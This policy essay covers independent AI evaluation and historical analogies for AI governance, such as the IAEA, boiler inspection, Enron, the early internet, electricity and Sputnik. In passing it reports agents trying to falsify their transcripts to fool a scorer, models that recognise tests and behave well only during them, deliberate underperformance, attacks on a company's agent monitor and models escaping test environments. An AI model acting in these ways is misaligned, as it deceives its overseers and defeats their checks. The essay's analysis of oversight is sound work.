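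### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. An evaluator can spend months inside an AI company and still learn little if it has too few people or doesn't know what would count as a failure. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, and Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of them.

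Small teams can find real problems if the question is narrow enough. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and discovered several new weaknesses. Apollo suggests organising all such work around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to disprove. One claim it will examine at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute this claim, but finding none would prove much less, especially if the evaluators saw only some of the records.

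Test results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because there are more sources of variation.

Misbehaviour is harder to detect in models that can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in testing and behave differently later. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of runs. They would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 runs, but would almost certainly see some if the model couldn't recognise tests.

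The agents in the July incident show that a model can misjudge a test as well as recognise it. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had found their answers, so they tried to falsify their records. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't built that check. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers protect people's ability to read models' written reasoning, since this is how researchers have learned much of what they know about models that underperform on purpose. The think tank fears that competition will push companies towards designs without readable reasoning.

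### Accreditation, shared funding and public tests

Evaluators could work to a common standard, and an outside body could accredit those that meet it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A standard could define the term and also cover conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a first set of minimum conditions, which Transluce will use in its report. But the forum's chair also works for Transluce, so the evaluators are partly writing their own rules.

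State law could make some of this compulsory. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. A register helps people identify auditors but doesn't make their methods reliable. If Reuel is right that researchers can't yet properly evaluate even simple AI systems, an official certificate might give the public more confidence than the tests deserve. Standards also take time to write, and a standard for testing chatbots would have helped little with 1,200 agents working together.

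A second idea is for companies to pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire the evaluators, so that no evaluator's income would depend on the company it was examining. This could be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $67,000 of computing a day, and at that rate a four-month assignment of 80 working days would cost over $5 million, or about half of what the American government's testing center reportedly receives in a year. Most investigations would cost less, because theirs involved an unusual amount of data. The larger problem is that a company could contribute to the fund and still refuse to let the evaluators see its records.

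Public test tools would let anyone repeat a result without asking permission and would cost outsiders much less than a team on site. But developers can train models on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which is why ARC Prize keeps its games private. Some tests for hacking or biological skills could also help people who want to do harm. And public tools work only on models the public can use, so outsiders could not have used them to test the prototype that led the July attack.

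Some critics want compulsory investigations after serious incidents, as happens after plane crashes. The investigators wouldn't need to worry about being invited back, the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described in their footnote. But a company that expected a hostile investigation might report fewer incidents, so the law would also need a way to discover unreported ones. Hugging Face noticed this incident because it was the victim, but when misbehaviour stays inside a company's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

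## Nuclear weapons, steam boilers, the internet and electricity as models for AI policy

Critics who want compulsory investigations of serious AI incidents take the idea from aviation, where such investigations have been required for decades. Many proposals for AI policy start the same way, with someone naming an older technology, arguing that AI resembles it, and recommending the institution or policy that went with it. People mostly cite Y2K and February 2020 when they argue over whether to believe a warning, and they cite nuclear weapons, boilers and electricity when they argue over what a government should do. Each comparison holds only if AI now resembles the earlier case in the relevant way.

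| Past case | What its advocates want for AI | What has to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | An international inspection agency | Inspectors can find and count something scarce |
| Steam boilers | Independent inspectors | Inspectors can recognise an unsafe system |
| The audits of Enron | Evaluators whom developers don't pay | Money is what biases the results |
| The early internet | Few rules at first | People can correct early mistakes later |
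| Electricity | Resilience to harm rather than limits on the technology | AI spreads slowly through the economy |
| Sputnik | Faster American development, or tighter export controls | The rival really is catching up |

### Nuclear weapons and an inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material into bombs. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence. Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

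In October, Sam Altman told his staff about three possible ways to govern superintelligence, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives a fuller account in Chinese. The three were an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. Altman preferred the agency and opposed the single company, but said OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree.

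Nuclear technology and AI both have civil and military uses, could do enormous harm, and set rival powers racing. Nuclear weapons have spread less than people once feared. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, recalls President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* counts nine today, but calls this "hardly inevitable", because the knowledge spread quickly and even fairly poor countries could build a bomb if they tried hard enough.

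Inspection was possible because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors check a plant's accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock counted at the end

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg, it should have 510 kg. If inspectors find 502 kg, the missing 8 kg is enough for one bomb. Even for nuclear material, this method has limits. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. Inspectors can only count material they know about, and in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites.

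Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to bomb material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them propose controlling chips as governments control bomb material. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

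Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and expect Chinese companies to eventually learn to make their own. A trained model is also software, so anyone who has it can copy it. Hatz adds that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive.

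Another difference is that the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb ever has. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continued, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would need only about 156 of the same chips four years later, after six halvings, and inspectors looking for clusters of 10,000 chips would miss it.

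One study in Hatz's review argues that checking compliance could still be manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. This seems right for the most powerful models, because companies use efficiency gains to build better models and still need enormous numbers of chips. Inspectors could therefore track chips to find out who might be training a frontier model. Tracking chips is much less useful for stopping the spread of a dangerous ability that already exists, especially once somebody has published the model. Vermeer likewise thinks an IAEA for AI could fit if the dangerous kind of AI requires large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor.

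Countries would also have to agree to the inspections. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it appeared to preserve America's lead, and tested its own bomb in 1949. According to a study Hatz cites, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could badly damage the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Altman told the New Delhi summit that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, so on his timetable an agency that took as long as the nuclear one would arrive far too late.

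Many critics add that AI has had no event comparable to Hiroshima. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, says that the incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure. In partial reply, Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's does to policymakers now, which makes uncertainty alone a poor reason to wait.

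Hatz thinks critics who list differences between AI and nuclear weapons miss much of the comparison's value. Researchers also use it as a source of concepts, a warning about what fails, and a reason to consider bold ideas, and none of these uses requires a close likeness. This is a fair defence of the research, but Hatz selected only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample can't show that nuclear history is more useful than other history. Altman's proposal to create an agency does require a likeness, at least in that AI must also have something inspectors can check.

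Horowitz and Kahn would rather work through bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for products and services already in wide use. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, look instead to the UN's climate panel, which reports on the science but doesn't inspect anyone. Governments take part in the panel's work, which makes them more likely to accept its findings. A similar panel for AI would be easier to set up than an inspection agency, but a country could endorse every report and still build any AI system it wanted.

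### Steam boilers, Enron and who should do the testing

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 businessmen responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now test everything from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use this history to argue that trusted outside assessors should be in place before an AI disaster happens.

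Insurance matters as much as inspection, because an association that insures a boiler loses money if its inspector misses a crack, whereas an AI evaluator who misses a danger mostly risks embarrassment. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer cheaper cover to companies that undergo credible assessments, but admit this would be difficult. If 2 in 1,000 boilers explode each year and each explosion costs $50,000, an insurer needs about $100 a year per boiler to cover the losses. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once.

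Boiler inspectors could also fill a boiler with water and raise the pressure above its normal working level to see whether it held. AI evaluators have no equally good test, and some models can detect when somebody is testing them. But the boiler associations also started without a complete set of standards, and agreed on common rules for boiler materials only in the early 1880s, about 15 years after the first association began work. AI evaluators could similarly learn by inspecting, provided they can see enough failures.

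Koivula and Tlaie leave out a warning from TÜV's later history. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV Süd, one of the TÜV companies, certified that a mining dam at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. TÜV Süd denies legal responsibility. The mining company, Vale, had hired and paid the inspectors, which shows that an old and respected inspection body can have the same conflict of interest as a new one.

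Koivula and Tlaie do discuss that conflict, using the example of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it, mainly consulting. Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

They propose that AI companies pay for assessors through a common fund, with each contributing about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each leading company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million. At the rate of computing that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI, $10 million would pay for fewer than two four-month investigations. Assessors would also have to move to a different company after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies do.

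The Enron comparison is an imperfect fit for AI because Andersen had access to Enron's accounts and established rules for judging them. AI evaluators often lack both comparable access and established rules, and paying them from a fund would not provide either. Still, Koivula and Tlaie cite research finding that financial incentives bias ordinary audits in management's favour, so money probably matters even where access is good.

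After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to oversee auditors. It didn't set up a common fund, so companies still pay their own auditors. A similar restriction on services for AI would raise questions about assessors such as Goodfire, whose work for OpenAI is closer to consulting.

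The AI industry may set some standards itself. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want to launch a standards body in late 2026 or early 2027, but that they disagree about whether it should test models or leave testing to others.

### The early internet and light regulation

Opponents of early AI rules often cite the internet of the 1990s. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a bill that would let AI developers apply for relief from federal rules, and said he had modelled it on how Congress and President Clinton treated the early internet. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and a year later the Clinton administration told federal agencies to let private companies take the lead in online commerce. American companies went on to dominate the internet, and Cruz wants them to dominate AI too.

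According to Vermeer, the Defense Department paid for the first internet research, and the National Science Foundation ran the main network until 1995, when it handed the infrastructure to private companies. He says this may be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector. But he notes that nobody saw the early internet as a threat to human safety or national security, whereas people have worried about AI on both counts from the beginning. He therefore recommends the internet's model only for AI that poses minimal risks.

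The US government did heavily regulate one part of the early internet by treating strong encryption as a weapon and restricting its export, and the result supports Cruz. Vermeer reports that determined foreign users obtained it anyway, American software companies lost sales, and the weak versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. He warns that controls on openly available AI models could fail in the same way.

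The usual reply to Cruz is that light regulation let serious harms build up. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) says it brought 10% of the early internet to a halt within a day, and that nobody had an emergency team or a plan. The Defense Department's research agency then founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The paper recommends investing in monitoring and testing before AI has its equivalent of the first worm. The 10% figure is uncertain, since Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, recalls that somebody guessed that there were 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

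The response team also didn't prevent much worse attacks. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cites an estimate that worms cost the world economy over $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. One of them, SQL Slammer, had scanned over 90% of the internet within ten minutes. The team could warn people and coordinate repairs, but it couldn't make Microsoft write safer software. According to Healey, that took pressure from customers and policymakers. Microsoft then stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees learned to write more secure code.

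Healey, who led an investment bank's response to several of these worms, thinks AI will bring such attacks back by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. He reports that attackers now first exploit a newly disclosed flaw within about three hours, down from ten months five years ago, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install a fix. Most flaws are never exploited, so the danger is smaller than these figures imply, but organisations that wait until an attack begins will have little time to respond.

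Strict rules in 1995 would not necessarily have been better. The internet's benefits were probably worth far more than $250 billion, and legislators might have written rules against the wrong dangers. Vermeer cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can see a technology's effects while it is new and easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. He declines to say whether governments should have kept more control.

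The argument for waiting therefore depends on how easily people can correct a mistake. Microsoft could repair Windows after the worms, but a company that publishes a dangerous AI model can't take it back. So the internet's history is a better argument against early rules on chatbots than against checks before a company publishes a model that could be dangerous.

### Electricity and slow diffusion

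The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that companies may invent new AI methods quickly, but the economy will take decades to adopt them because people and organisations have to change how they work.

Factories are their main historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

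Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there will be time to adapt, and that policy should aim at resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They favour measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and better defences where attackers would use AI. They are wary of restricting who can have powerful models, since this could concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less prepared when the technology spreads anyway.

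One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI needs no new wires, so it can spread faster. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having a tool differs from relying on it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Figures Altman gave a year later also support their point, since fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users tried its stronger reasoning models on a given day before OpenAI released GPT-5.

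A more serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, could speed up its own development and adoption. The blogger Scott Alexander and researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very fast AI progress, make this argument in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). An AI system that can read a company's files in an afternoon may not need the years of adjustment that factory owners needed with electricity.

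Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in September 2025. They explained that a "normal" technology can still be unpredictable and change society enormously, as electricity and the internet did. They also distinguished quick access to AI from the slow changes in organisations that produce its economic effects. Two months later they published a joint statement with several of their opponents. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagree about how likely that is. Electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to the AI that firms are buying now, but not to whether a different kind of AI is coming.

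The Hugging Face breach counts against the argument from slow diffusion, because it shows that a model can cause harm before any customer has used it. The response to Mythos fits the electricity comparison better because repairing software is a form of resilience, but that response also depended on Anthropic restricting the model.

Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, prefers the nuclear comparison to electrification because AI also carries risks to whole systems and needs coordination between countries. The better comparison depends partly on the danger in question. A bank worried about badly trained staff can learn from how factories adopted electricity, while a government worried about a stolen AI model can learn more from the control of plutonium.

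### DeepSeek as a "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. Six days later the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957. The next day the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The widely reported training cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and left out research, staff and failed experiments.

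People used the comparison, and the alarm that prompted it, to support different policies. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in March when it asked the White House to protect AI companies from differing state laws.

The original Sputnik is also a warning against inferring too much from a rival's achievement, which many of these advocates may not have intended. The satellite led to useful investments, including NASA and the research agency that later paid for the beginnings of the internet. But it also fed a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, which John F. Kennedy used in his 1960 campaign. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles.

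CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation on 30 September 2025 that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

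These results don't show that the alarm in January was mistaken. The American models CAISI tested included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, so DeepSeek could have been close to the best models in January and well behind by September.

CAISI, which ran the tests, also had an interest in the results. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and the administration had directed it in its AI plan to examine Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that American AI "dominates". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused the government of turning ordinary weaknesses into a security scare, and pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden back door or theft of data.

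The interest is most visible in what CAISI chose to measure. For example, it tested whether models repeat the Chinese government's claims but ran no matching test for the American government's claims. The scores are easier to trust because DeepSeek's models are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of the work.

Epoch AI, which is independent of both governments, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If time horizons double every four months, seven months is 1.75 doublings, so the best Chinese model could handle tasks about 30% as long as the best American one could. That gap is substantial at any one moment, but the American government has only about seven months to prepare before a similar Chinese model appears, often as a free download.

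Claims about particular models need evidence beyond the average delay. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) stated in September that free Chinese models such as GLM 5.2 already had "Mythos-like capabilities", but cited no test. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so an average delay would put a Chinese equivalent in November. September is possible, since the gap has sometimes been as short as four months.

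The Sputnik comparison also assumes that being first matters most. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the contest may depend more on which country puts AI to use across its economy. If he is right, the slow electrification of factories is a more relevant comparison for the rivalry with China than Sputnik.

### How often such comparisons decide anything

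Nobody seems to have counted how often historical comparisons have decided AI policy. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy the rules for those technologies. His study can show which comparison suits which kind of AI, but it can't show whether officials take that into account.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI, from a brain to a weapon to the new electricity. Maas argues that such comparisons influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems politicians notice, which solutions they consider and how courts apply the law, though he doesn't claim that the influence is overwhelming. In a 2011 experiment he cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were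 more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but policing was the more popular answer in both groups. A 2014 follow-up by Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor, though the original researchers later reported new data in which the effect reappeared.

There is little evidence that studying history improves decisions. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues describe a workshop that used past cases to plan AI policy. They thought the approach was promising, but recommended designing future workshops so that researchers could measure whether the history helped. Khong's study of Vietnam is better evidence that analogies can shape a major decision.

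The comparison with nuclear weapons is the most famous, but it seems to have influenced AI policy less so far than product safety rules have. Altman has been proposing an IAEA for AI since 2023, and no such agency exists. The EU's AI Act is already law, and Hatz notes that it borrows from product safety rules, which makes it more like boiler inspection than arms control. Maas warns that treating AI as a product can miss dangers that arise during development, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.
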